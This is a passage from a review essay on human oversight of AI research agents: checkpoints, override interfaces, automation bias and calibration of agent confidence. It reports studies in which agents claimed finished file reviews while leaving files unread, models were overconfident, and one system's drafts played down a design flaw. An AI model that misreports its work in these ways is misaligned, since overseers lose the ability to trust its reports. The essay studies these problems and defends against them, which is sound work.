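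This back-and-forth suits someone exploring a new field, but a systematic review has to set its method in advance. A team could explore first, write the protocol using what it has learned, and then steer the system only through changes it records as amendments.

### Does stepping in improve the result?

The largest experiment on this question used everyday chores. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 crowdworkers handle six tasks, including an alarm, a flight booking and a currency exchange, with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, some could do both, and some could do neither. The share of tasks with a correct result was:

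| | Agent acts alone | User can change actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's own plan** | 54% | 53% |
| **User can edit the plan** | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was significant, but the averages conceal effects in opposite directions.

In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. Only 10–13% of people who could edit the plan got a correct result. Nobody else did, including those who could change the agent's actions, because the software didn't let them add a missing step once the run had started.

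In the alarm task, by contrast, the agent's plan was already correct, and success fell when participants could edit it. The rate dropped from 95% to 75% if the agent then acted alone, and from 89% to 82% if participants could also change its actions.

In the travel task, the plan was correct too, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting users change the agent's actions raised success from 3–6% to 22–23%.

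People need to be able to intervene at the stage where the fault is. Editing a sound plan can spoil it, and this probably happens more often now, because models from late 2026 write much better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo. But of the 717 runs in which the plan had the top quality score, a third still ended wrongly, and in about half of those the agent had passed a wrong detail to a tool. An agent reviewing lung cancer trials could likewise follow a perfect plan and copy the wrong row.

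He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, 90% and 97% of people trusted a flawed plan for booking a television repair. Editing didn't make people better judges, since trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time in all four groups. One participant wrote that they mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

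The plans did look fine, with numbered steps that covered most of what the user had asked for. A research plan can be convincing in the same way. "Search, screen, extract, pool" is a reasonable outline for almost any systematic review, and a reader may not notice that it omits which patients' results to extract.

He and colleagues suggest showing each step beside the action it will lead to, so that a user would see two transactions turning into one. They also suggest letting people change the plan during the run. One of their participants proposed testing a plan and revising it based on the result. He and colleagues suggest that the agent could simulate the whole run before anyone decides where to step in. A review team can do something similar by running the agent on three trials the team has already extracted by hand. If the agent picks the wrong row in one of them, the team can fix the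 instruction before running the agent on the other 37.

### What it costs to pay attention

Participants who edited plans in this experiment reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They were also less confident in the plans, which may have been appropriate given how often the results were wrong.

Watching a run is tiring even for an expert who doesn't intervene. Yang and Weng list continuous monitoring as a limitation of ResearStudio, whose GAIA runs take about 25 steps and 20 minutes on average. Watching 40 trials of that length would take more than 13 hours.

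Systems usually let people choose where to look. In Cocoa, a researcher can do the steps that need judgment and let the system run the rest. Yang and Weng plan to add alerts that flag likely errors, which would save a lot of time but could lead users to stop looking for errors the alerts miss. A team can also focus mostly on the first few trials, because a rule the reviewer corrects there will apply to all later trials, while correcting it at trial 38 means redoing 37 extractions.

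### Steering toward the expected answer

An expert who believes the drug works can bias the review without entering any false figures. Suppose the agent misreads eight of the 40 trials, four in the drug's favor and four against it, and each misreading is proportionally as large as the one from 0.84 to 0.62. If the trials carry equal weight, the errors cancel out and the pooled ratio is still correct, at 0.95. The expert then rechecks only the results that look bad for the drug and fixes the four errors among them. The share of correct figures, the usual measure of accuracy, rises from 80% to 90%, but the pooled ratio falls to 0.92 because all the remaining errors favor the drug.

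Rewriting queries until the agent finds supportive studies, or asking it to reconsider only unwelcome conclusions, would have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues observed users adjusting the agent's responses to fit their expectations and called this active cooperation. Deep Cognition also learns which queries and websites a user prefers and applies those preferences to later searches. If a historian tended to choose papers supporting one date for the *Res Gestae*, the system might start to favor similar papers without being told to. HiPaper's collections carry a related risk, because a one-sided selection of papers will produce a one-sided synthesis, even with accurate citations.

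None of these studies gave participants a reason to want a wrong answer and measured how often they steered toward it, so the size of the problem is unknown. The problem is also hard to separate from the benefit of steering, because experts steer well partly by having expectations, as the headhunter did when he or she correctly expected to find a complete list of companies.

One design shows users evidence against their assumptions. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, present a system that breaks a decision into editable parts, such as goals, assumptions, options and consequences. For each assumption, it retrieves passages from a report the user has supplied and labels them as supporting, neutral or contradicting. It switches off contradicted assumptions, which then don't feed into later steps unless the user switches them back on. In one example, a student planning a career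 restores an assumption about how quickly he can master technical skills, because he thinks his own situation matters more than the report. That might be good judgment or wishful thinking, but he has seen the evidence against it. He can also change the weight of each criterion, which reorders the options, so he could adjust the weights until the career he already prefers ranks first.

Chang and colleagues compared Criticality with ChatGPT 5 Pro in a study of 13 people who used both. Raters who didn't know which system a participant had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better. This is encouraging, but someone who has already made up their mind could also use such a tool to write a stronger argument for a bad decision.

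Designers also rely on records of what people changed. Cocoa's finished plan shows which steps the researcher did, and ResearStudio keeps a history of changes to files. These records would expose someone who deleted an inconvenient trial, but not a reviewer who fixed only four of eight errors, because the logged corrections would all be right and the log wouldn't show which figures the reviewer chose not to question.

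A review team can guard against this by turning each correction into a rule and applying it to all 40 trials, whatever their results. It can also hide the results during the check. A reviewer can tell from the row label "Completed treatment as planned" that the agent used the wrong row, without seeing whether the number beside it favors the drug.

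## At which points should the system stop for a human decision?

Hiding the results while someone checks the row labels works only if the agent waits for that check before it pools anything. A checkpoint makes it wait: the system stops there and cannot go on until a person decides. Suppose the agent takes 25 steps for each of the 40 trials. The team could choose among five rules for stopping it:

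| Rule | Stops in this review | Would it expose the misread 0.62? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at every step | About 1,000 | Yes, if the reviewer spots one bad line in a thousand |
| A few fixed checkpoints | Perhaps 4, including one before pooling | Yes, if the reviewer checks the row labels there |
| Stop when uncertain | Depends on the agent's confidence | Only if its confidence in that row is low |
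| Stop when stuck | A few, such as when a full text is missing | No, because the agent found a number |
| No stops | 0 | No |

A stop takes the reviewer's time but can save more time later. Let *p* be the chance that something is wrong at that point, *L* the time needed to repair it later, and *c* the time the stop takes. As before, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer notices and *r* the share of those they put right. Stopping saves time on average if *pdrL* is greater than *c*.

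The best places to stop are decisions that many later steps depend on. For example, if the rule about which patients to use has a 10% chance of being wrong, a reviewer would catch and fix 80% of such mistakes, and rechecking 40 trials later would take 400 minutes, then a stop saves 32 minutes on average, while reading the rule takes perhaps 10. For a routine search query with a 2% chance of a mistake that takes 5 minutes to repair, a stop saves about 5 seconds on average, less than it takes to read the query. These estimates assume that someone will eventually find the error. If nobody will, the team also needs a stop before anything it can't take back, such as publication.

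### Three gates in social science research

The most direct test of fixed checkpoints is the experiment from June 2026 in which Zhu and colleagues had three reviewers grade AI-assisted research. Their system, HLER (short for Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), takes a dataset and produces a social science paper. It has three checkpoints, which they call gates:

1. **Research question.** A person picks one of the questions the model proposes. No estimates exist yet, so the person can't choose the question with the most striking answer.
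2. **Identification strategy.** This is the argument for reading a statistical association as cause and effect, for example because a comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise. The person approves it before seeing the final estimates, and so can't pick the method that gives the result they hoped for.
3. **Publication.** The person reads the finished paper and decides whether to release it. This gate has to come after the results, but it comes before anyone else can rely on them.

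Zhu and colleagues compare the gates to preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see their results. Preregistration relies on researchers to follow that plan, whereas HLER's software withholds the estimates until the person has decided.

HLER also limits the language model to proposing questions, criticizing methods and writing, while fixed R scripts prepare the data and compute the estimates. In the comparison arm, the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote its own code for these steps, and the system moved from stage to stage without stopping. Zhu and colleagues fixed the design and grading rubric in advance, then ran each version 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 runs in all.

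| Share of runs | HLER | No gates or fixed scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Identification credible | 65% | 31% |
| Text consistent with the results | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

Invented references or facts were the main problem in 21 of the comparison runs and 3 of the HLER runs. Text that misreported the results was the main problem in 18 of the comparison runs and 3 of the HLER runs. Late-2026 models may make fewer of these mistakes without any gates, so the gap between the two groups could be smaller today.

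The comparison system did worst on a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where it failed in 88% of runs, against 16% for HLER. A search of PubMed, the index of medical literature, found only two papers on this dataset and thousands on each of the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that structure like HLER's helps most with material that is scarce in the model's training data, which would matter a lot to historians. But the evidence for this pattern is thin. The gap between the systems was 72 percentage points on the register and 44 on the dataset where it was smallest. With only 25 runs of each system on each dataset, the 95% interval for the difference between those gaps runs from about −3 to 59 points, which includes zero.

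### How much of the improvement comes from the gates?

The failure rates depend on an unusual way of counting. If a person at a gate refuses to approve a paper because of a design flaw, the run counts as a success, since the flawed claim goes no further. This is how 35% of HLER's 100 runs could fail on identification while only 16% counted as failures, so at least 19 runs with a weak identification strategy didn't count as failures.

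Counting this way is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad papers out of circulation. But the comparison system had no gate, so none of its flawed runs could be discounted in the same way. If we count defects the same way for both systems, at least 35% of HLER's runs had one, compared with 72% of the comparison system's. HLER would then have roughly halved the defect rate at best, instead of cutting it by more than three quarters.

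A person could bring the failure rate to zero by refusing every paper and citing a flaw each time, but this would produce no research. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many papers the gates stopped or whether any of those were sound, so we can't estimate *f*, the share of correct verdicts that people wrongly overturn. HLER probably still produced more sound papers than the comparison system, up to 65 per 100 runs against 28.

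The reviewers weren't told which system had produced each run, but only an HLER run could end with a refusal at a gate. They could therefore have guessed the system in exactly the cases where the counting rule matters.

The paper also gives little information about the people at the gates. It refers to a human "PI", or principal investigator, without stating how many there were or what they knew about each subject. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how long these people spent, what they looked at or whether they would have agreed with each other. HLER also ran "gate-specific approval agents" that the comparison system lacked. The paper doesn't explain what these agents did, so AI may have made some of the judgments at the gates.

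Zhu and colleagues did try to separate the gates from the fixed scripts. They ran the system another 80 times on two Chinese health surveys, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Runs counted as failures | Gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 20% | 35% |
| Model writes its own code | 45% | 70% |

With the fixed scripts in place, adding gates reduced failures from 7 in 20 to 4 in 20, an improvement of 15 points (95% interval −12 to 40). If gates had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about half the time. Without the scripts, the improvement was 25 points (−5 to 50). The average of the two improvements is 20 points, with an interval from about 0 to 40.

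The same calculation for the fixed scripts gives 30 points (10 to 50), so the experiment provides better evidence that the scripts helped than that the people did. It is hard to tell how the scripts helped, though, because data and coding errors were the main problem in only one run of each arm of the larger experiment. The reviewers recorded only one main problem per failed run, so they may have recorded a false conclusion but not the coding error that led to it.

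Software can also make proposed questions more feasible without a human decision. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, tested an earlier version of the system in March by comparing the questions it proposed with and without a summary of the dataset's variables. Before any person had selected among them, 69 of 79 questions (87%) were feasible with the summary, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) without it.

In one run from the June experiment, the system proposed to study whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, using city residents as the comparison group. The question passed the first gate. At the identification stage, the fixed scripts showed that the two groups had already been on different paths before the scheme began, which ruled out the comparison. The second gate was meant to stop this flaw, but the run continued, and the model's early drafts played the problem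 down. Several rounds of AI review made the problem more prominent, and the person refused to approve the paper at the last gate, before publication, when the system had already written the whole paper.

### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues also derive how much attention a researcher should give to a gate. They divide the research into blocks, such as preparing the data or writing the paper. For each block, the researcher has one unit of attention, spends a share λ of it at a gate for that block and spends the rest on general oversight of the project. In simplified notation, the quality of the block's output is

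*Q* = *Q*₀ × exp(*w*(1 − λ)) × exp(−χ*n* exp(−*g*λ))

where

- *Q*₀ is the quality the agent would reach before oversight and coordination problems come in,
- *n* is the number of candidate outputs the agent generates for the block,
- χ (chi) measures how similar the candidates are in quality, with a high value meaning very similar,
- *g* is how much a unit of attention achieves at the gate,
- *w* is how much it achieves in general oversight.

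General oversight raises quality through the first exponential. The second represents a "coordination burden" that lowers quality as the agent produces more candidates, and attention at the gate shrinks that burden. Moving a little attention to the gate gains χ*ng* exp(−*g*λ) in the logarithm of quality and loses *w*. The best split is where these are equal:

λ = (1/*g*) × ln(χ*ng*/*w*)

For example, with χ = 2, *n* = 5, *g* = 4 and *w* = 2, the researcher should spend 75% of their attention at the gate. If the agent produces one candidate instead of five, the share falls to 35%. If χ*ng* is no larger than *w*, the best share is zero and the block shouldn't have a gate.

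The last result is the most useful, because it allows for blocks where a gate wastes time. But a review team can't use the formula to decide where to put a gate, because it only divides the attention already assigned to a block, not a researcher's day between blocks. Nobody has measured *g* or *w* for real research. The role of χ is also odd, because the formula assigns more attention to the gate when the candidates are about equally good, which is when choosing between them matters least. The model also assumes that gates improve quality, so it can't provide evidence that they do.

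### Comparing seven levels of intervention

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of stopping rules in AutoResearchClaw, the system that drafts machine learning papers and checks its own numbers. It works in 23 stages. They ran it on GPT-5.3-codex for ten topics under seven modes, from no intervention to approval at every stage:

| Mode | Where it stops | Valid papers | Mean quality (1–10) | Acceptable papers | Share of valid papers |
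|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 | 25% |
| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 | 50% |
| CoPilot | The same three, plus hypotheses, analysis of results and draft | 8 | 7.27 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Thorough | The end of each of eight phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 | 43% |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 | 50% |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 | 37.5% |
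| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 | 50% |

A score of 5 or more counted as acceptable, and the mean covers only valid papers. Liu and colleagues conclude that human help at a few important decisions works better than full autonomy or approval at every step.

The difference between early and late stops makes sense because late guidance can keep claims in line with the results but can't supply missing results. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system had time to run. Of the 13 invalid papers across all modes, 11 failed when the system would not write a draft, mostly because the experiments had produced no usable measurements.

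However, no people took part in these runs. Liu and colleagues scripted the interventions in advance, and each mode received the same text at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step therefore got all the guidance that CoPilot got, plus many approvals without guidance at other stages. Liu and colleagues think those approvals added noise. The approvals can't have caused fatigue, which is the usual reason to expect approval at every step to go badly. The experiment shows how much good advice at particular stages might help, but not whether an expert would give good advice there or still be reading carefully by the twentieth stage.

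The scores are doubtful too. Liu and colleagues describe only one topic in detail, and its score came from the system's own final quality check. They name no outside judge for the other topics. CoPilot and several other modes also received scripted guidance at several stages, including the quality check, so the guidance could have influenced the score as well as the paper.

Chance probably explains some of the differences, since CoPilot had only two more acceptable papers than Step-by-Step. When Liu and colleagues kept the best of three fully autonomous attempts, mean quality rose to 5.62. That was higher than every mode in the table except CoPilot, although only 3 of the 10 papers were acceptable. For a team short of time, rerunning the agent is a serious alternative to adding stops, provided that someone can tell which attempt is best.

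### Learning where to pause

AutoResearchClaw also has a rule called SmartPause, which estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses if the estimate is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where they often overrode it and lets a stage run if they nearly always approved. In the lung cancer review, it might keep pausing for decisions about which patients to include but stop pausing for decisions about publication years.

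SmartPause treats an approval as evidence that the system was right, but a person can approve without looking. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time when it picks a table row. A careful reviewer who notices 80% of the errors overrides 8% of its choices, while a careless one who notices 20% overrides only 2%. A careful reviewer would also override 2% at a stage where the agent is wrong only 2.5% of the time, and SmartPause can't distinguish the two cases. It therefore raises the threshold and stops for the careless reviewer less often.

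The mistake then tends to persist. Once the system stops pausing at a stage, nobody overrides anything there, so the system gets no new evidence that the stage is unreliable. A careful reviewer who joins the project later won't be asked to check that stage either. A reviewer who changes correct entries out of habit can cause the opposite problem, because each change makes the system pause more often.

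As a safeguard, a team could have the system pause on a small random share of decisions, whatever its threshold, and send those to a second person. The team could also plant a few known errors and ignore the approvals of anyone who misses them. Some checkpoints, such as the one before pooling, should stay in place however often people approve there.

Liu and colleagues ran SmartPause only as part of CoPilot, where a script gave the approvals, so no real reviewer's habits could influence it.

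### Does an agent's confidence show when it is wrong?

SmartPause and similar rules also need uncertainty estimates that track errors. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives such a rule for a weaker model that can pass its work to a stronger one. The weaker model keeps updating its estimated chance of success and hands over the work when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The derivation shows that the rule's value depends on calibration, meaning that tasks rated 80% likely to succeed should succeed about 80% of the time.

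Agents have mostly been bad at judging whether they will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks. The models solved between 22% and 35% of them. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each solution, it estimated the chance of success at between 61% and 77% on average. Estimates made during a run usually fell as it went on, but by almost the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. A system that paused when confidence fell would therefore have interrupted successful and failed runs about equally.

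In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to scholarship, in which five open-weight models searched the web to answer hard questions. They measured how well confidence separates success from failure using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through a run and 0.85 at the end.

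Confidence was a much more useful warning of failure at the end of a run than halfway through. Pausing halfway whenever confidence was below 80% would have been only slightly better than pausing at random, because 68% of the paused runs went on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of the run, flagging confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

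Li and colleagues attribute the weaker signal from search agents' halfway confidence to how often these agents change direction. Confidence halfway through a run may refer to a lead that the agent is about to drop. On programming tasks, where it is harder to abandon earlier work, halfway confidence was more informative, with an AUROC of roughly 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models they tested. When confidence was low, automatically restarting after a finished run gave more correct answers than automatically making the agent rethink midway, for a similar number of steps.

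This suggests that a review team should ask the agent for its confidence after it finishes a trial and before its figures are pooled. The confidence figure needs adjusting, because these models were still far too confident at the end. A team could instead rank the 40 trials by confidence and check the lowest first, which only requires the order to be right. A misread row might still rank near the top, because the agent found a clear number in the right table.

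Other ways of estimating uncertainty are promising. Kaddour and colleagues asked the reviewing model to look for bugs instead of judging whether the solution was correct, which made it less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered all its estimates by a similar amount. The other two models lowered theirs more for failed solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant. A team can also stop the system where two different models disagree, which avoids asking an agent to assess itself.

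Training may help more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating a confidence at each step that matched how the whole task turned out. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain came from the model learning that long runs tend to fail. With the effect of length removed, AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81. In live runs, the trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent might warn a team which trial reports to extract by hand, but not when it has misread an easy one.

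An agent's account of its work is a poor guide to when a person should step in. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across twelve models, agents asked to review a set of files left some unread in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed to have finished or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed about 1.8 times as many planted defects as agents that read everything. A checkpoint can instead rely on the log of tool calls. If the agent opened only 37 of 40 trial reports, the software can stop the run for a human decision, whatever the agent claims.

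### Stopping to ask for missing information

Agents have improved much faster at recognizing that they lack information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (April 2026) took programming and database tasks that models could already do, and removed or made unclear three to five necessary details in each. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick" pit stops without a definition of quick. Agents could ask for help from a language model playing the human, which answered only questions about details that were actually missing or unclear. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks when given all the details, but only 4–24% when they had to ask for them.

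By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65% on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in April. Opus 4.6 had scored 24% in the original paper, so the leaderboard and paper figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is clear. The tasks are nearly impossible without asking questions, so a model can't reach 77% just by guessing well. The leaderboard doesn't show how many unnecessary questions the models asked. The original paper accounted for these by combining the share of questions that were relevant with the share of gaps that the agent asked about, so that an agent couldn't score well by asking about everything.

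How often an agent asks also depends on its instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions for several commercial coding agents in May and gave them a new tool for asking questions. The share of tasks solved by OpenAI's Codex rose from 7% to 53%, while the share solved by Anthropic's Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%. The wording that helped one agent most did little for the other. A review team that changes its model or software should therefore retest whether the agent asks when it should.

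These results are encouraging for vague criteria. An agent that reaches a trial with both randomized and non-randomized patients may now stop and ask whether to include it. But the agent that misread the hazard ratio had nothing to ask about, because the protocol was clear and the table was complete.

An agent can also identify exactly what is missing, such as a supplement with the survival data, but be unable to find it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep searching or ask a person who also attends to other agents. Once the agent has finished all the work that doesn't need the missing item, the best policy uses two thresholds for the number of failed searches to determine whether it should search again or ask. An agent with a lot of other work may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits. In the lung cancer review, it could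 ask about the supplement early and extract the other 39 trials in the meantime. The reviewer would then get more questions, but none would hold up the whole run.

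## What should an override do, and why do people approve without checking?

At the checkpoint before pooling, the reviewer opens the results table and sees that 0.62 came from the wrong row. Correcting the number in that cell would not be enough to fix the review.

### One correction from start to finish

The reviewer needs to be able to confirm an entry, correct it or reject it. These choices lead to different results:

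| What the data file then contains | Pooled hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| The agent's entry, 0.62 (0.48 to 0.80) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.97) |
| No entry, because the reviewer rejected it | 0.95 (0.83 to 1.09) |
| 0.84 with the old interval, 0.48 to 0.80 | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.04) |
| 0.84 with its own interval, 0.68 to 1.04 | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |

Rejecting the entry drops the trial from the pooled result. Dropping it is correct if the trial reports no usable figure, but a reviewer who presses "reject" to mean "this number is wrong" would exclude a sound trial.

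If the reviewer changes only the hazard ratio, the trial would keep the wrong weight, because the pooling script calculates each trial's weight from its confidence interval. The pooled result would be close enough to correct that probably nobody would notice. Software could catch this particular error, because 0.84 lies outside the interval 0.48 to 0.80. A safer design lets the reviewer click on the correct row and copies all its figures together.

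The software should then save the old entry, the new entry, the reviewer's name, the date and a reason that someone else can check. A colleague can check "protocol requires all randomized patients, see page 7" but not "fixed error". The agent's 0.62 should stay visible beside the correction so the team can count the agent's mistakes and look for the same one in other trials.

Next, the software reruns the pooling script. The new interval includes 1, so the sentence "the drug lengthens life" no longer follows from the data. The software can use a dependency graph to find that sentence, but a person should rewrite it. If a coauthor has already approved the abstract, the software should cancel that approval, because the coauthor approved a different result.

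Finally, the team must be able to reverse an override, since reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the agent correctly records 0.91 for all randomized patients in another trial, and the reviewer replaces it with 0.78 from a row headed "per protocol". That row covers the patients who followed the trial's treatment plan, but the reviewer thinks it covers the patients that the review's protocol asks for. If the reviewer gave the row heading as the reason, a colleague can see the misunderstanding and restore 0.91. The software should add the reversal to the history without deleting the earlier change, then recalculate.

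### Verify, modify or reject

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (March 2026) describes a working interface of this kind in AgentSLR, which uses language models to screen papers on infectious diseases and extract data from them. The reviewer sees the paper on the left and the AI's completed form on the right, with the supporting passages highlighted. They can verify an entry, modify it or reject it as a false positive. The software flags modified entries as "Revised" so that the developers can study the system's errors. The description doesn't mention recording reasons, recalculating results or reversing a change.

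The interface was still a prototype, with field tests only planned, and the paper doesn't report how many entries experts verified, modified or rejected. The closest evidence comes from a separate audit, in which six epidemiologists checked a sample of extractions by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

| Type of data | Extractions judged relevant | Fields judged correct |
|---|---|---|
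| Epidemiological parameters, such as death rates | 66% | 77% |
| Models of how a disease spreads | 40% | 83% |
| Outbreaks | 61% | 80% |

If experts had made the same judgments in the interface, they would have rejected between a third and three fifths of the extractions and corrected about a fifth of the fields. They said the false positives were usually easy to identify. Mistakes about which people a number described may be harder to spot. For parameters, the auditors judged the unit correct 96% of the time and the value 81%, but the population group only 49%. The misread hazard ratio was also this kind of error, since a real number was attached to the wrong patients.

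An interface also needs to let reviewers add entries that the AI missed. Gpt-oss-120b produced at most 47% of the parameter records that human reviewers had extracted from the same papers. Reviewers can't verify, modify or reject a missing record, and nothing on the screen prompts them to look for it.

### Checkpoints that need only a click

Islam and colleagues built CoSLR, a literature review system with three mandatory checkpoints. The researcher must approve the search strategy, select the papers and validate the final report. In September 2026, they published a survey of 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, who had used it for about 15 minutes in late 2025. One question asked how much they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking":

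| Rating out of 5 | Participants |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 22 (34.9%) |
| 3 | 22 (34.9%) |
| 1 or 2 | 19 (30.2%) |

Islam and colleagues interpret a rating of 4 or 5 as willingness to accept unchecked output. The rating measures a stated attitude after brief use, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone skipped a check. No participant completed a full review or put their name on a published result. People might be more careful when their reputation is at stake, or less careful after hundreds of papers.

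Participants who identified as researchers gave high ratings less often than the others (30% versus 43.5%), but the difference was not significant. People who expected CoSLR to save more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more. Since nobody had timed a real review, both answers may partly reflect general enthusiasm for AI.

Researchers can pass each of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single confirmation. Islam and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, requiring more where an error would do the most damage, such as making the researcher open a cited source or confirm particular claims against the evidence.

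### Why people accept a wrong answer

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Accepting 0.62 with the table open would be an error of commission, and failing to look for a trial the agent missed would be one of omission.

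Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least and most experienced groups both rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced. The suggestions were simulated, and the first ten were always right to build trust, so the figures don't show how often radiologists accept wrong suggestions in ordinary practice.

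Workload probably makes the problem worse. *The humanitarian AI paradox* reports that automation bias may increase under time pressure and uncertainty, and among people who aren't specialists. All three conditions could apply to a tired research assistant extracting data in an unfamiliar field.

Reviewers may also stop checking because they rarely find errors. If an agent gets 99% of its figures right, there is about a 60% chance that the first 50 contain no errors. A reviewer who checks all 50 and finds none may reasonably conclude that checking is pointless.

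The experiment closest to the misread hazard ratio suggests that a few early successes don't have this effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, which made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the remaining seven. But four of those seven were wrong for everyone, so the experiment can't show what happens after hundreds of correct figures.

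Fluent writing is another suspected cause. An agent might make a false claim, such as "among all randomized patients, the hazard ratio was 0.62", in the same confident tone as a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers, is consistent with it, but explanations add arguments as well as fluent prose, and either could have persuaded people.

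### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some interfaces make people think before they can accept an answer, a technique that researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to request it. The results for 199 participants were:

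| | No AI | AI with ordinary explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did worse on these questions than those who had no AI. Forcing also didn't significantly improve overall performance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

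The overall figures imply that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. They chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. If their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong stayed the same, but the AI was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69% overall with ordinary explanations and 65% with forcing. So forcing may be better suited to less accurate AIs.

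Later tests have given mixed results. In two experiments described in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, participants who got part of an explanation and had to work out the rest accepted fewer wrong answers than those who got no explanation, but more than those who got a full one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

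Asking people questions about an AI's work is another form of cognitive forcing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for office tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

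People who got questions about assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and significantly less often than people who got "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. A regression that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the assumption questions to less accurate judgments than no questions. The experiment therefore provides weak support for either kind of question. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although people who got them accepted faulty drafts most often.

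People may accept a computer's wrong advice even after reaching the right answer themselves. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians did this in 6% of cases.

For data extraction, deciding before seeing the agent's answer can also defeat the purpose of using an AI. At 20 minutes each, extracting 400 figures this way would take more than 130 hours. A reviewer could instead decide only which patients a figure should cover, then see which row the agent chose. This would take perhaps a minute per figure and directly target the error that produced the 0.62, but it needs testing.

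### Evidence for and against each option

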